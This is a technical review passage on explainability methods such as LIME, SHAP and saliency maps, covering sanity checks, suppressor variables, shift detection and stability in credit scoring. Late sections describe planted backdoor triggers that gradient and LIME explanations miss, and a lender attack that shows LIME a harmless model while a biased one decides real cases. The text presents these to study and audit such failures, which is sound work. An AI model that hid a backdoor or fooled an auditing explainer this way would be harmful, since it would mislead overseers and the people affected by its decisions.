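| Method | Film reviews | Abusive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
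|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe (free paraphrases) | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Over 30 random seeds, the 95% confidence interval for LIME's average score was ±0.003 or narrower, so random error doesn't explain its low scores. Mihaila and colleagues conclude that broken text is the main problem.

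Another possible explanation for LIME's low scores is that they were computed for the wrong class, which could systematically reverse its ranking of the words. Uninformative samples should bring a score close to 0.5, but LIME scored 0.255 on ungrammatical sentences. Reversing its ranking would give 0.745 on those sentences and 0.664 on abusive posts, both better than any score in the table. The paper also gives LIME's default kernel width as 0.75, while the package documentation gives 25 for text.

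Agreement with human annotators does not measure faithfulness either. A classifier may rely on words that no person would mark, as the newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting", and a good explanation should then differ from the human annotations. LIME-LLM may even be biased towards human judgements, because its instructions specify a target label and forbid synonyms for important words, so which words the language model treats as important can affect the samples.

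LIME needs no dataset to delete words, but LIME-LLM's neighbourhood, and therefore its explanation, depends on the text its language model was trained on. With the same classifier and film reviews, the score was 0.681 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the neighbourhood and 0.578 when GPT-4.1 did.

### Realistic samples and copied features

Realistic samples can make it harder to isolate the effect of a single feature. Mihaila and colleagues object that free paraphrasing changes vocabulary, syntax and tone together, so a linear surrogate can't separate their effects. The same problem arises in tabular data whenever the samples preserve strong correlations between features.

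The clearest case is a model that computes f(x) = x₁ when the data contain a second feature, x₂, that is an exact copy of x₁. If LIME without bins draws the features independently, then apart from a slight effect of the penalty, the surrogate's weights are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, which the model ignores.

With realistic sampling, x₁ = x₂ in every sample, so all pairs of weights that add up to 1 fit equally well, as with the thermometers. LIME's regression has a ridge penalty, which is a penalty on squared weights, so it minimises

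v · (1 − w₁ − w₂)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

where v is the variance of the samples and λ is the penalty per sample. The two weights enter in the same way, so they are equal at the minimum. Setting the derivative to zero gives w₁ = w₂ = v/(2v + λ), which is close to 0.5 for a small penalty. The surrogate's weights are therefore about (0.5, 0.5), and half of the credit goes to a feature that the model ignores. More samples don't change this.

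If the copy is imperfect, more samples do help. Suppose both features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and the total penalty is 1. The expected weights are about (0.75, 0.25) with 100 equally weighted samples and (0.99, 0.01) with 5,000, because the penalty per sample shrinks. By contrast, Shapley values that fill in missing features realistically give x₂ almost half of the credit however much data there is, because knowing x₂ helps to predict the output.

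Strong correlations also increase random error. If the surrogate's misfit behaves like independent noise, a correlation of 0.99 multiplies the variance of each coefficient by 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50. CALIME, another method in Khadka and colleagues' comparison, infers causal relationships from the training data and generates samples that follow them. Its average R² was 0.61, better than LIME's 0.50, but its Jaccard index was 0.44, half of LIME's. The increase in random error may partly explain the low Jaccard index.

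Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should be true to the model or true to the data. The argument for being true to the model is that (1, 0) correctly describes f. Someone debugging the model, or checking whether a lender's formula uses a prohibited feature, needs an explanation that gives no credit to unused inputs. Such an explanation also predicts what happens if x₂ changes alone, as when a sensor fails or an applicant corrects one entry on a form. For these purposes, the unrealistic samples are useful because they separate features that always occur together in the data.

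The argument for sampling realistic inputs is that the model's choice between two copies of a feature may be arbitrary. Another training run could have produced f(x) = x₂, which gives the same output for every real case. With realistic sampling, LIME gives all four of the earlier thermometer models weights of roughly (0.5, 0.5), while independent sampling gives each model different weights. A scientist who uses the model to learn about temperature, rather than about the model, has little reason to care about those differences. The realistic explanation also doesn't depend on outputs that training never constrained.

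Independent sampling shows what the model would do if one feature changed and the others did not. This is usually what an explanation of a model should show, provided that the changed inputs could occur or that the analyst wants to know how the model would handle them. Realistic sampling is better suited to showing how the model's outputs vary with the feature among real cases.

A weight of 0.5 is an awkward answer even to that second question, because among real cases the output rises by 1 whenever x₂ rises by 1, and the same is true of x₁. The weights of 0.5 come from splitting this single association across the two features. An analyst interested in the association can measure it directly by comparing the model's outputs for real cases with different values of x₂, without fitting a surrogate to both features at once.

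## Experiments in which the right answer is known

With natural data, nobody knows exactly what a correct explanation would contain. If a saliency map misses the object in a photograph, the map may be wrong, or the classifier may be using the background. Experimenters can reduce this doubt by altering the training data or the model so that they know in advance something a correct explanation must show. The simplest requirement is that the explanation should change when the experimenter destroys what the model has learned.

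### Resetting weights and shuffling labels

An edge detector turns a photograph into a line drawing without a model or training data, yet its output can look very similar to a saliency map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) therefore introduces two tests that an edge detector would fail.

The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and compares the maps before and after. Adebayo and colleagues reset the layers cumulatively, from the output down to the input, and also one at a time. The second test trains another network on the same images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, though it does no better than chance on new images. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps couldn't explain how the scans relate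 to the diagnoses.

The tests used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and its product with Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU unit. Its maps barely changed even when every weight was random. They did change when the network was trained on shuffled labels, but they still covered most of the digit.

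A random network can produce a plausible map because its architecture already responds to edges. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network that slides one three-by-three filter over the image, applies a ReLU to each result and sums the outputs. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights from the positions where the ReLU is active. In an evenly grey area, the ReLUs are all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same value. Near an edge, some are active and others are not, so the value changes and the outline appears whatever the filter's weights are.

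With integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input, the shape of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the rank correlation between the signed scores before and after randomization fell to zero almost immediately. The shape remained visible because both methods multiply a quantity derived from the model by the input.

### Measuring the change

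Whether a method passes can depend on how the experimenter compares the maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended integrated gradients on these grounds in *A Note about*, a reply to *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). The earlier paper had used absolute values and included every pixel. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero for any network, so maps from different networks match at the nearly 80% of pixels that are black in a typical digit image.

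If a share k of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other scores are positive and unrelated, the rank correlation is

3k / (3k + (1 − k)²)

The correlation is 0.86 for k = 0.5 and 0.98 for k = 0.8, so two unrelated networks would seem to have nearly identical explanations. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4. They got roughly the same value (0.424) by multiplying the images by random vectors, so the remaining agreement comes from the images. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero. The later study by Adebayo and colleagues reports results with and without signs, but people usually look at unsigned maps, where the problem remains.

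LIME's default explainer for tables has a similar weakness because of the multipliers in its coefficients for linear models. If the multiplier is 20,000 for salary and 15 for age, two models with unrelated random weights of similar size will almost always both rank salary first.

The opposite error is also possible, because a noisy method can pass without being informative. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, examined the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. Apart from small constants, one of its factors is

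2σ_AB / (σ_A² + σ_B²)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches and σ_AB is their covariance. If both variances are 1, a covariance of 0.5 gives 0.5 and unrelated noise gives 0. A method that ignored the model and returned new random numbers each time would therefore get the best possible score. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which may account for part of their success.

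Binder and colleagues also ran an occlusion test. They replaced the regions that each map ranked highest with blurred copies and measured how the class probability changed. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients and integrated gradients. This contradicts the ranking from the randomisation tests, though replacing whole patches may favour smoother maps.

Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, add a formal threshold to the test that resets one layer at a time, and they include LIME. A method counts as sensitive to a layer if the SSIM between its explanations before and after the reset is below 0.99. This threshold is lenient, probably too lenient to be informative for LIME, because two LIME runs with different random seeds can fall below 0.99 even on an unchanged model. The comparison needs a control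 in which LIME explains the same model twice.

### Dependence on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images can determine the result of a sanity check. In a picture of a digit on a black background, the digit is the only thing to respond to, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it. Similar maps therefore wouldn't prove that the method ignores the model.

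They describe this as confounding, since the task determines both the trained model and the images on which the experimenter compares the maps. Their revised criterion averages over tasks t:

Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · Pr(t | x)

Here S is the saliency map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. They applied the formula above to tasks in which the trained network must rely on a feature that a random network has no tendency to favor. In one task, half the digits lacked their lower part, and the network had to detect whether it was missing. In another, some images contained a digit and a shape, and separate networks learned to identify the digit or the type of shape. A third used pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label.

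In the examples shown, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the relevant object, and their maps differed from those of random networks. This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. It doesn't make the method safe for debugging, because a single task is enough to make the revised criterion nonzero. A developer whose task resembles ordinary digit recognition could still get the same map from a good network and a useless one.

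The effect of the input multiplier also depends on the type of data. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) reset the layers of an image network and of BERT. For images, removing the multiplier from integrated gradients nearly halved the SSIM between the original and randomised maps. For text, the similarity was close to zero with or without the multiplier. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the explanation adds up their scores, so the positive and negative contributions of the input largely cancel.

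Binder and colleagues also object to resetting only the upper layers. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after the reset. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, the class scores also stay correlated with the original scores after a single layer is reset, so a faithful map should change only partly. This is a good reason not to rank methods by how quickly their maps change, but it doesn't apply to a method whose maps persist after every layer is reset.

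### Revised tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to repair the weight test in two ways. The first averages each explanation over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing it, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. The SSIM for gradients and SmoothGrad rose strongly, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap between methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on one ImageNet network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise explains at most part of the original differences.

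The second version doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores in each map into bins, computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, and reports

(ξ after resetting all weights − ξ before) / ξ before

Hedström and colleagues expect a random model to have a less orderly explanation, so they treat a higher value as better. By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, reversing the original result. But the histogram doesn't record positions, so a map that moved from the dog to the sofa while keeping the same scores would get zero, as if nothing had changed. Random attributions also didn't always rank last.

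Hedström and colleagues compared the tests by measuring how consistently each one behaved under small and large disturbances, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Across 16 settings, the original test scored 0.52 to 0.69. The averaged version (0.53 to 0.69) and the entropy version (0.55 to 0.74) improved on it only slightly. Hedström and colleagues also conclude that all the explanation methods pass the basic yes-or-no test, because every method's explanations changed at least somewhat when the weights became random.

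Researchers have kept using the original tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to networks that locate objects. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to a newer image classifier and found that randomizing the final layer reduced rank correlation more sharply than ordinary correlation, so the choice of measure still affects how sensitive a method appears.

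### Pictures with an uninformative half

A stricter test specifies which part of the image the explanation should highlight. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah and colleagues (2021) built each image from two blocks, a handwritten digit and a patch that contains no information about the class, with the digit in either the top or the bottom half. In networks with ordinary training, the gradients highlighted the uninformative half as well as the digit. Adversarial training largely removed this effect.

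A linear model shows how the gradient can be nonzero for an empty half of an image. Let t and b be the values of the top and bottom halves. The half with the digit has the value +1 or −1, which is also the label, and the empty half has the value 0. The model f = t + b is always right, and its gradient is (1, 1) for every image, including those with nothing in the bottom half. Suppose instead that the digit is at the top in every training image. Then b is always 0, so gradient descent never changes its weight. If that weight starts at 0, the gradient is (1, 0).

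The two models agree on every image with the digit at the top, but their gradients on those images differ because of where the digits were in other training images. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage.

Whether the gradient (1, 1) is wrong depends on the question. It correctly shows that putting a digit in the empty half would change the output, but not which half produced the output for this image. The product of gradient and input does show this, since it is zero for the empty half. LIME would also show it if its fill colour matched the empty half, because removing a patch there would then leave the image unchanged.

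Shah and colleagues also tested natural images by training new classifiers on images that kept only the pixels ranked highest or only those ranked lowest by gradient. If gradients highlight useful features, classifiers trained on the highest-ranked pixels should perform better. This prediction could fail badly for ordinary networks but held for adversarially trained ones.

### Spurious signals that nobody suspects

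The LIME paper's newsgroup example is encouraging because a reader who sees "Posting" among the important words will notice that it has nothing to do with religion. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo et al., 2022) tests the harder case in which the user doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks that verifiably relied on artefacts added to the training images, then checked whether explanations would reveal that reliance.

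The tested methods were ineffective when the user didn't know the artefact in advance, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. A heatmap can mark the background as important, but it can't show whether the network uses the colour, the objects or the blur there.

Feature attributions also suggested reliance on artefacts in networks that didn't use them. False alarms matter a lot when most models are sound. If 10 of 100 models are flawed, and a reviewer flags 70% of the flawed models and 30% of the sound ones, the reviewer will flag 7 flawed models and 27 sound ones.

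### Suppressor variables

A good model can rely on a feature that is unrelated to the label. Suppose one microphone records a signal y, which is +1 or −1 and is also the label, plus traffic noise n with variance 1. A second microphone records only the noise:

x₁ = y + n, x₂ = n

The second recording, x₂, contains no information about y by itself. But subtracting it from x₁ removes the noise, so the model f = x₁ − x₂ is always right. The sign of x₁ alone is right only 84% of the time if the noise is normally distributed. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable.

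In this example, y = 1 and n = −1, so x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1. The Shapley values below use an average output of zero.

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| LIME without bins, ignoring its penalty | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, features filled in independently | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, features filled in realistically | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with the label across the data | 0.71 | 0 |

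Every explanation assigns importance to x₂, and two of them assign importance only to x₂. Realistic sampling doesn't change LIME's weights here, because f is linear and the two features are not perfectly correlated.

The amount of credit depends on how the noise is distributed in the training data. If the second microphone adds its own noise with variance v, the best linear predictor of y has the weights

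w₁ = (1 + v)/(1 + 2v), w₂ = −1/(1 + 2v)

With v = 1, the weights are 0.67 and −0.33. The second weight shrinks toward zero as the microphone gets worse at recording the traffic, although its recording is unrelated to the label throughout.

Wilming and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for many explanation methods in a two-feature classification problem with correlated noise. Most methods gave the suppressor feature nonzero importance, which Wilming and colleagues regard as a serious limit on what people can conclude from such explanations.

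They are right about one common use, since a medical researcher who reads the scores as a list of disease markers would wrongly include x₂. But the credit given to x₂ correctly describes the model, which would do worse without it. The covariance between each feature and the model's output is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so the researcher could use it to find markers, but it would be a mistake to use it to decide which microphone to remove.

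### Flaws outside the user's dataset

A model can also behave correctly on every example its user has and fail on inputs the user has never seen. Suppose someone trains a traffic-sign classifier to read any sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit. Let s measure how closely part of the image matches the sticker, and let the planted flaw add 10 · ReLU(s − 0.9) to the speed-limit score. For an ordinary image with s well below 0.9, the added term and its gradient are both zero, so the gradient map is identical to that of a classifier without the flaw. LIME removes patches from the image and doesn't add stickers, so it will normally give the same explanation for both classifiers too. In a trained network, the flaw's effect on ordinary images may not be exactly zero, and it might leave traces in their maps, but this isn't guaranteed.

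LIME's default sampler for tables has a slight advantage because it combines column values that never occur together in the data. Suppose the flaw adds 1 to the output when the values of two columns fall in a particular pair of bins, and the input falls in neither bin. With ten columns and default settings, this changes the coefficient of each of those two columns by about −0.08. If the flaw requires four columns to fall in particular bins, the change is only about −0.005, which random error would normally hide. Even the larger change would mean little to a user who has no model without the flaw for comparison.

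In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark from 12 planted flaws of this kind. They argue that tools which analyse a given dataset can only reveal features that the user can sample in advance. They tested 16 attribution and saliency tools on images that contained the trigger, which is an easier test than a user would face, and the tools still often failed to identify it. They also tested methods that don't need such images because they generate new inputs to provoke a chosen output.

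### From planted cases to natural data

A single failure on data with a planted signal is enough to refute a general claim, such as that gradients always mark the informative part of an image. A success is harder to generalize to natural data, because experimenters usually plant a strong signal in a definite place, while a hospital's images may contain many weak clues that overlap with signs of disease.

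Even when researchers control the data, they can't be sure which features the model uses. Yona and Greenfeld know the correct maps for their tasks only because a network can't reach high accuracy without attending to the right object. Their network for pairs of photographs reached about 77% accuracy, so it could have used the irrelevant photograph when it made some of its errors. Researchers could make the experiment more reliable by also changing the irrelevant object and checking that the output stays the same.

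Researchers working with natural data often avoid needing a known answer by keeping only the features that an explanation ranks highest and measuring how well a model predicts the label from them. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, show that this test can give misleading explanations high scores. If the experimenter asks for an explanation of the true class, methods such as LIME and SmoothGrad can rank evidence against that class last, and the remaining features may predict the label better than the complete input. In their illustration, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, but dropping "denies" from the note "pt denies chest pain" could make the chance look like 80%.

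Using the model's predicted class prevents the true label from leaking in this way, but the explanation can still make the prediction look too certain. A planted signal avoids this problem if the experimenter scores the explanation by whether it finds the signal. For a hospital worried about a specific artefact, such as a scanner's label in the corner of its images, the most relevant test is to plant a similar mark in its own training data and see whether its staff can find it from the explanations.

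## Explanations in changing populations and in practice

A bank's explanations can change from one year to the next because the applicants differ, the bank has retrained the model, or it has given the explainer a newer dataset. The lecture slides *Increasing Trust in Explanations* separate two kinds of variation that field studies often mix: variation between repeated explanations of one fixed model, and variation that appears when the model changes.

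### Saliency maps in unfamiliar places

Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, trained ResNet50 to recognise animals in about 11,000 photographs from wildlife cameras at four locations. They left one location out of training each time and compared Grad-CAM maps for familiar and unfamiliar locations. They rated each map by blurring the photograph, restoring its pixels in the map's order of importance, and measuring how quickly the model's score for the correct animal recovered. Faster recovery gives a higher rating.

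| Training | Familiar locations | New location |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.778 | 0.584 |
| GroupDRO, which concentrates on the worst-performing location | 0.742 | 0.597 |
| IRM, which looks for features that predict equally well everywhere | 0.612 | 0.520 |

Within each row, only the photographs differ, so they account for the drop. It is less clear which property of the photographs matters. With ordinary training, the network recognised only 46% of the animals at new locations, and the averages don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Li and colleagues report that maps can be unreliable even when the prediction is correct, but their evidence is a set of example pictures. Low accuracy doesn't fully explain the scores, because the location with the lowest map score (0.517) had the second-highest accuracy. A useful control would be to train a second network on the new location and score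 both networks' maps on the same pictures.

In the examples, the maps highlight branches as well as animals. If the network relies on branches, the maps are faithful and the problem is what the network learned.

A second experiment used plain gradients. The model predicted how built-up each of 997,022 grid cells of land would be, and Li and colleagues left out one of nine world regions at a time. They compared the feature importances with those of models that experts had verified, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for the opposite one. The average fell from 0.535 in familiar regions to −0.113 in new ones, but this average hides a sharp split:

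| New region | Agreement with expert-verified models | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Oceania | 0.855 | 0.00015 |
| Africa | 0.810 | 0.00075 |
| East Asia | 0.779 | 0.00146 |
| Europe | 0.100 | 0.00243 |
| South Asia | −0.504 | 0.00226 |
| North America | −0.653 | 0.00054 |
| North Africa | −0.707 | 0.00071 |
| South America | −0.837 | 0.00036 |
| Russia | −0.856 | 0.00008 |

Russia had the worst agreement and the smallest prediction error. The error is probably small because most of the land there is empty, so a model can predict it well using almost any features. Monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the reversed importances. But the agreement measure tests whether an explanation is plausible to experts, not whether it is faithful to the model.

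Li and colleagues also propose a remedy. During training, they blend two images x and x′ of the same class from different locations and require the maps g to blend in the same way:

g(τx + (1 − τ)x′) ≈ τg(x) + (1 − τ)g(x′), where τ is a random number between 0 and 1

A model could meet this requirement by giving every pixel the same score, so the method also penalizes the sum of absolute scores. At new wildlife locations, the map score rose from 0.584 to 0.644 and accuracy from 46.1% to 53.0%. But consistency by itself is a poor goal. In a test on another image collection, the penalty alone made the maps 64% more consistent but lowered accuracy from 74.6% to 71.2% and the map score from 0.758 to 0.698.

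### Detecting a changed population

A lender may wait years to learn whether new borrowers repay. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, uses explanations to look for changes before any outcomes arrive:

1. Explain a set of cases from the training population that the model did not train on.
2. Explain the new cases with the same model.
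3. Train a classifier, the detector, to tell from an explanation which of the two sets it belongs to.
4. Measure the detector's AUC, here the chance that it ranks a random new case above a random old one. An AUC of 0.5 means that it found no difference.

For example, suppose a model computes x₁ + x₂ and ignores a third feature, x₃. All three features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 in the training population. The table gives the AUC of the best possible detector for each kind of data, ignoring LIME's random error.

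| Change in the population | Inputs | Predictions | Shapley values | LIME with default bins | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ rises by 1 and x₂ falls by 1 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| x₃ rises by 1 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Same inputs, different outcomes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the two changes cancel in the predictions but not in the Shapley values. In the second row, monitoring the inputs raises an alarm about a feature the model never uses. Monitoring gradients detects no change because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere. Monitoring LIME detects a change because the share of people in the top quarter of x₁ grows from 25% to 63%, and they all get the largest coefficient.

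These figures assume that the explainer keeps its old reference data. If the analyst refits the explainer to the new population, LIME computes new quartiles and Shapley values start from a new average. The explanations then have the same distribution as before, and the AUC for both methods falls to 0.50. A monitoring system that routinely updates its reference data can therefore fail to detect the change in population.

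Mougan Navarro acknowledges the limit in the last row of the table. If a recession makes the same kind of applicant twice as likely to default, neither the model's outputs nor its explanations change. The method also cannot predict how much accuracy will fall.

The explanation method's advantage over simpler checks varied across experiments. When the new data contained a group that was missing from training, comparing the inputs one column at a time failed completely, while comparing predictions came fairly close to matching the explanation method. For changes between places and years, comparing columns did about as well as comparing explanations. The result also depends on the model. On a survey of software developers, decision trees with only one or two levels showed no effect from a new group, but more complex models did.

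#### LIME or SHAP

Mougan Navarro found that LIME and SHAP detected shifts about equally well, as the example suggests. He prefers SHAP for two reasons. The first is that LIME depends on how one defines the neighbourhood, so unstable explanations could cause false alarms or missed shifts. He did not measure this effect, but *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) provides some evidence for it. That paper uses a similar detector to test whether a model treats social groups differently, and its results on synthetic data were more stable with SHAP than with LIME.

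Random error should mostly cause missed shifts. If it were as large as the real variation in each Shapley value, the AUC of 0.84 would fall to 0.76. Equal random error in both sets doesn't create a difference between them, but changing the kernel width or reference data could. In the example, LIME's error with 5,000 samples is about 0.04, while the coefficients for different bins differ by at least 0.86.

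The second reason is computing time, which Mougan Navarro measured. LIME took far longer than SHAP, and the gap grew with the number of rows and columns. At its default setting, LIME would need five billion model outputs for a dataset of a million rows. But the comparison used TreeSHAP, a fast method that works only for models built from decision trees, so it doesn't show that SHAP would be faster than LIME for a neural network.

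### Rare defaults

Most borrowers repay, so credit data contain few defaulters. *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets* (Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan, 2024) found that LIME and SHAP became less stable as defaults became rarer. The study used British mortgage data from 2016 to 2020, and results were similar on two public datasets.

Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025), in *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, extended this to four public datasets and eight kinds of model, four ordinary ones and four variants that account for how much money each wrong decision would cost. For each default rate from 1% to 30%, they drew 25 training sets of the same size, retrained the model, refitted LIME and SHAP, and explained the same 300 test cases.

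For both methods, the scores varied more between training sets as defaults became rarer, especially at rates of 1% and 3%. The cost-sensitive models had less stable scores than the ordinary ones at every rate. Feature rankings mostly followed the same pattern, except on two datasets.

The experiment shows that the instability comes from the training data, but it does not isolate the effect of the default rate. Ballegeer and colleagues set the size of the training sets so that a 30% default rate uses every available defaulter. For their home-equity dataset, this implies about 3,760 rows, with about 1,130 defaulters at 30% and 38 at 1%. Two training sets at 30% contain the same defaulters, but two at 1% would share only about one, so the models at 1% learn from almost entirely different defaulters. Keeping the same 38 defaulters and varying only the number of people who repaid would isolate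 the effect of the default rate.

On the largest dataset, where 6.7% of borrowers defaulted, scores also became less stable when resampling raised the default rate to 25% or more, so the scarcity of defaults does not fully explain the instability.

Because each round changed both the model and the explainer's data, the results don't show how much of the instability comes from LIME. The model is probably the larger source, since thousands of rows give LIME fairly precise quartiles. One could test this by refitting LIME on new data with the model fixed, then retraining the model with LIME's data fixed.

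The measure of stability also gives minor features a lot of influence. It divides the standard deviation of each feature's score by the mean score, then averages the results across features. A major feature with a score of 0.50 ± 0.05 contributes 0.1, and a negligible one with 0.01 ± 0.01 contributes 1. LIME generally did better than SHAP on this measure, but that may only reflect LIME's wide default neighbourhood, which averages away differences between models.

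#### Adding artificial cases

Developers often balance a dataset with SMOTE, which creates artificial members of the rare class by interpolating between real ones. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, tested whether this makes explanations more stable. They trained four tree-based models on each of three datasets, with and without SMOTE, and added slight noise to 100 test cases. Their index is

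1 − (average weighted change in the scores) / (weighted size of the original scores)

The weights are proportional to 1 for the most important feature, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. Suppose the scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and noise changes them to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The weighted change is 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, the weighted size is 0.6 + 0.15 + 0.033 = 0.783, and the index is 0.81.

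SMOTE lowered the index for SHAP in nine of the twelve comparisons. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Dataset | Share of the rare class | Index without SMOTE | Index with SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who leave a telephone company | 26.5% | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| German credit | 30% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Employees who resign | 16.1% | 0.91 | 0.78 |

This does not necessarily contradict the credit studies, in which explanations were more stable when defaulters were less rare. Ballegeer and colleagues compared explanations from different models, while Văduva and colleagues compared explanations of slightly different inputs to one model, and a model can be stable in one sense but not the other.

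Some of the stability without SMOTE was not very useful. On the resignation data, the random forest had a stability index of 0.94, but its accuracy of 83.7% was slightly below the roughly 83.9% achieved by always predicting that the employee will stay. The forest detected so few resignations that there was little to explain. With SMOTE, it was better at detecting them, and its stability index fell to 0.77.

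Here too, the training data are the cause, because the test cases and the noise procedure stayed the same. SMOTE's artificial cases can change both the model and the baseline that SHAP compares predictions with. This is because the printed algorithm gives the tree explainer no separate reference data, and in that mode the explainer uses the number of training rows that passed through each branch. Văduva and colleagues also computed their index for LIME, but only without SMOTE, so they did not test how artificial cases affect LIME.

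Their noise is less realistic than they suggest. They describe it as 3% of each value, like a small error in a customer's income, but the algorithm standardises the columns first, so the noise is proportional to the value's distance from the column's average. A customer whose income is two standard deviations above average gets noise of 0.06 standard deviations, while one whose income is 0.1 standard deviations above average gets only 0.003.

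### Explanations in lending

This instability matters to lenders because they have to justify their decisions. Ballegeer and colleagues point to the EU's data-protection rules and its AI Act of 2024, which classes credit scoring as high-risk. They warn that unstable explanations expose banks to legal and reputational risks and confuse customers who are trying to improve their credit profile. They also cite a 2023 industry survey by the European Banking Authority in which Shapley values were the most common interpretability tool. A bank that retrains its model every quarter could give a customer different reasons for refusal each time, even if the customer's circumstances haven't changed.

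A lender can also exploit LIME's neighbourhood. *Increasing Trust in Explanations* describes an attack in which the lender trains a classifier to distinguish real applicants from artificial ones. The deployed system uses a biased model for inputs that look real and a harmless model for the rest. Since LIME mostly queries unrealistic inputs, it mostly explains the harmless model.

Suppose the biased model rejects every woman and accepts every man, the harmless model ignores sex, and 5% of LIME's samples pass as real. If passing doesn't depend on sex, LIME's coefficient for sex has a magnitude of only 0.05, even though sex decides the outcome for every real applicant. This failure is certainly caused by the difference between LIME's samples and the data, because the attack works only where they differ.

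The slides suggest two ways to identify unrealistic samples. One is to train the same kind of classifier the attacker uses. The other is to cluster the real data and flag samples outside the clusters. However, distances become less informative with many features, and the analyst has to choose the cluster settings. An auditor could use either method to estimate how much of LIME's total weight falls on unrealistic samples.

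### Recording the reference data

Woźnica and colleagues propose that auditors specify which data a company must use for its explanations. This would stop the company from choosing a dataset that makes its model look good, as someone could have done with the altered heart disease data. They recommend the training data because it is directly linked to the model, and suggest checking the model on other data as well.

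They don't specify what to record for each method. The table lists what another analyst would need to repeat an explanation and see what it compares.

| | LIME | Gradient map | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Version and output or class | Version, class, and whether the map is for a logit, a probability or a difference between logits | Same as for the local explanations |
| Data | For tables, the column statistics and the rows behind them; for images, the patches and fill colour | Any baselines, and the statistics that scaled the inputs; a plain gradient has no other reference data | The rows, their source and dates, the selection rule and the share of each group; separately, any reference data for the local explanations |
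| Settings | Bins, centre of the samples, distance, kernel width, and number of samples and features | Size and correlation of any added noise, number of copies or steps, and whether the map keeps signs | Weights, any rescaling, and whether the scores are signed, absolute or squared |
| Random error | Seed and variation between repeated runs | The same, if the method uses random noise or baselines | Standard error, especially for small groups |

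"Training data" is too vague an entry if the developer used SMOTE. Suppose 16.1% of employees resign, and 60% of those who resign work overtime, compared with 20% of those who stay. Then 26% of all employees work overtime, but after SMOTE balances the two groups to equal numbers, about 40% of the records show overtime. LIME would draw overtime in 26% or 40% of its samples, depending on which version of the training set it received.

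A pooled score needs separate entries for the reference data used for the local explanations and the rows to explain, because the two datasets have different roles. An analyst who monitors a population should keep the reference data fixed and change only the rows to explain. If both change, the score is no longer comparable with scores from earlier years.

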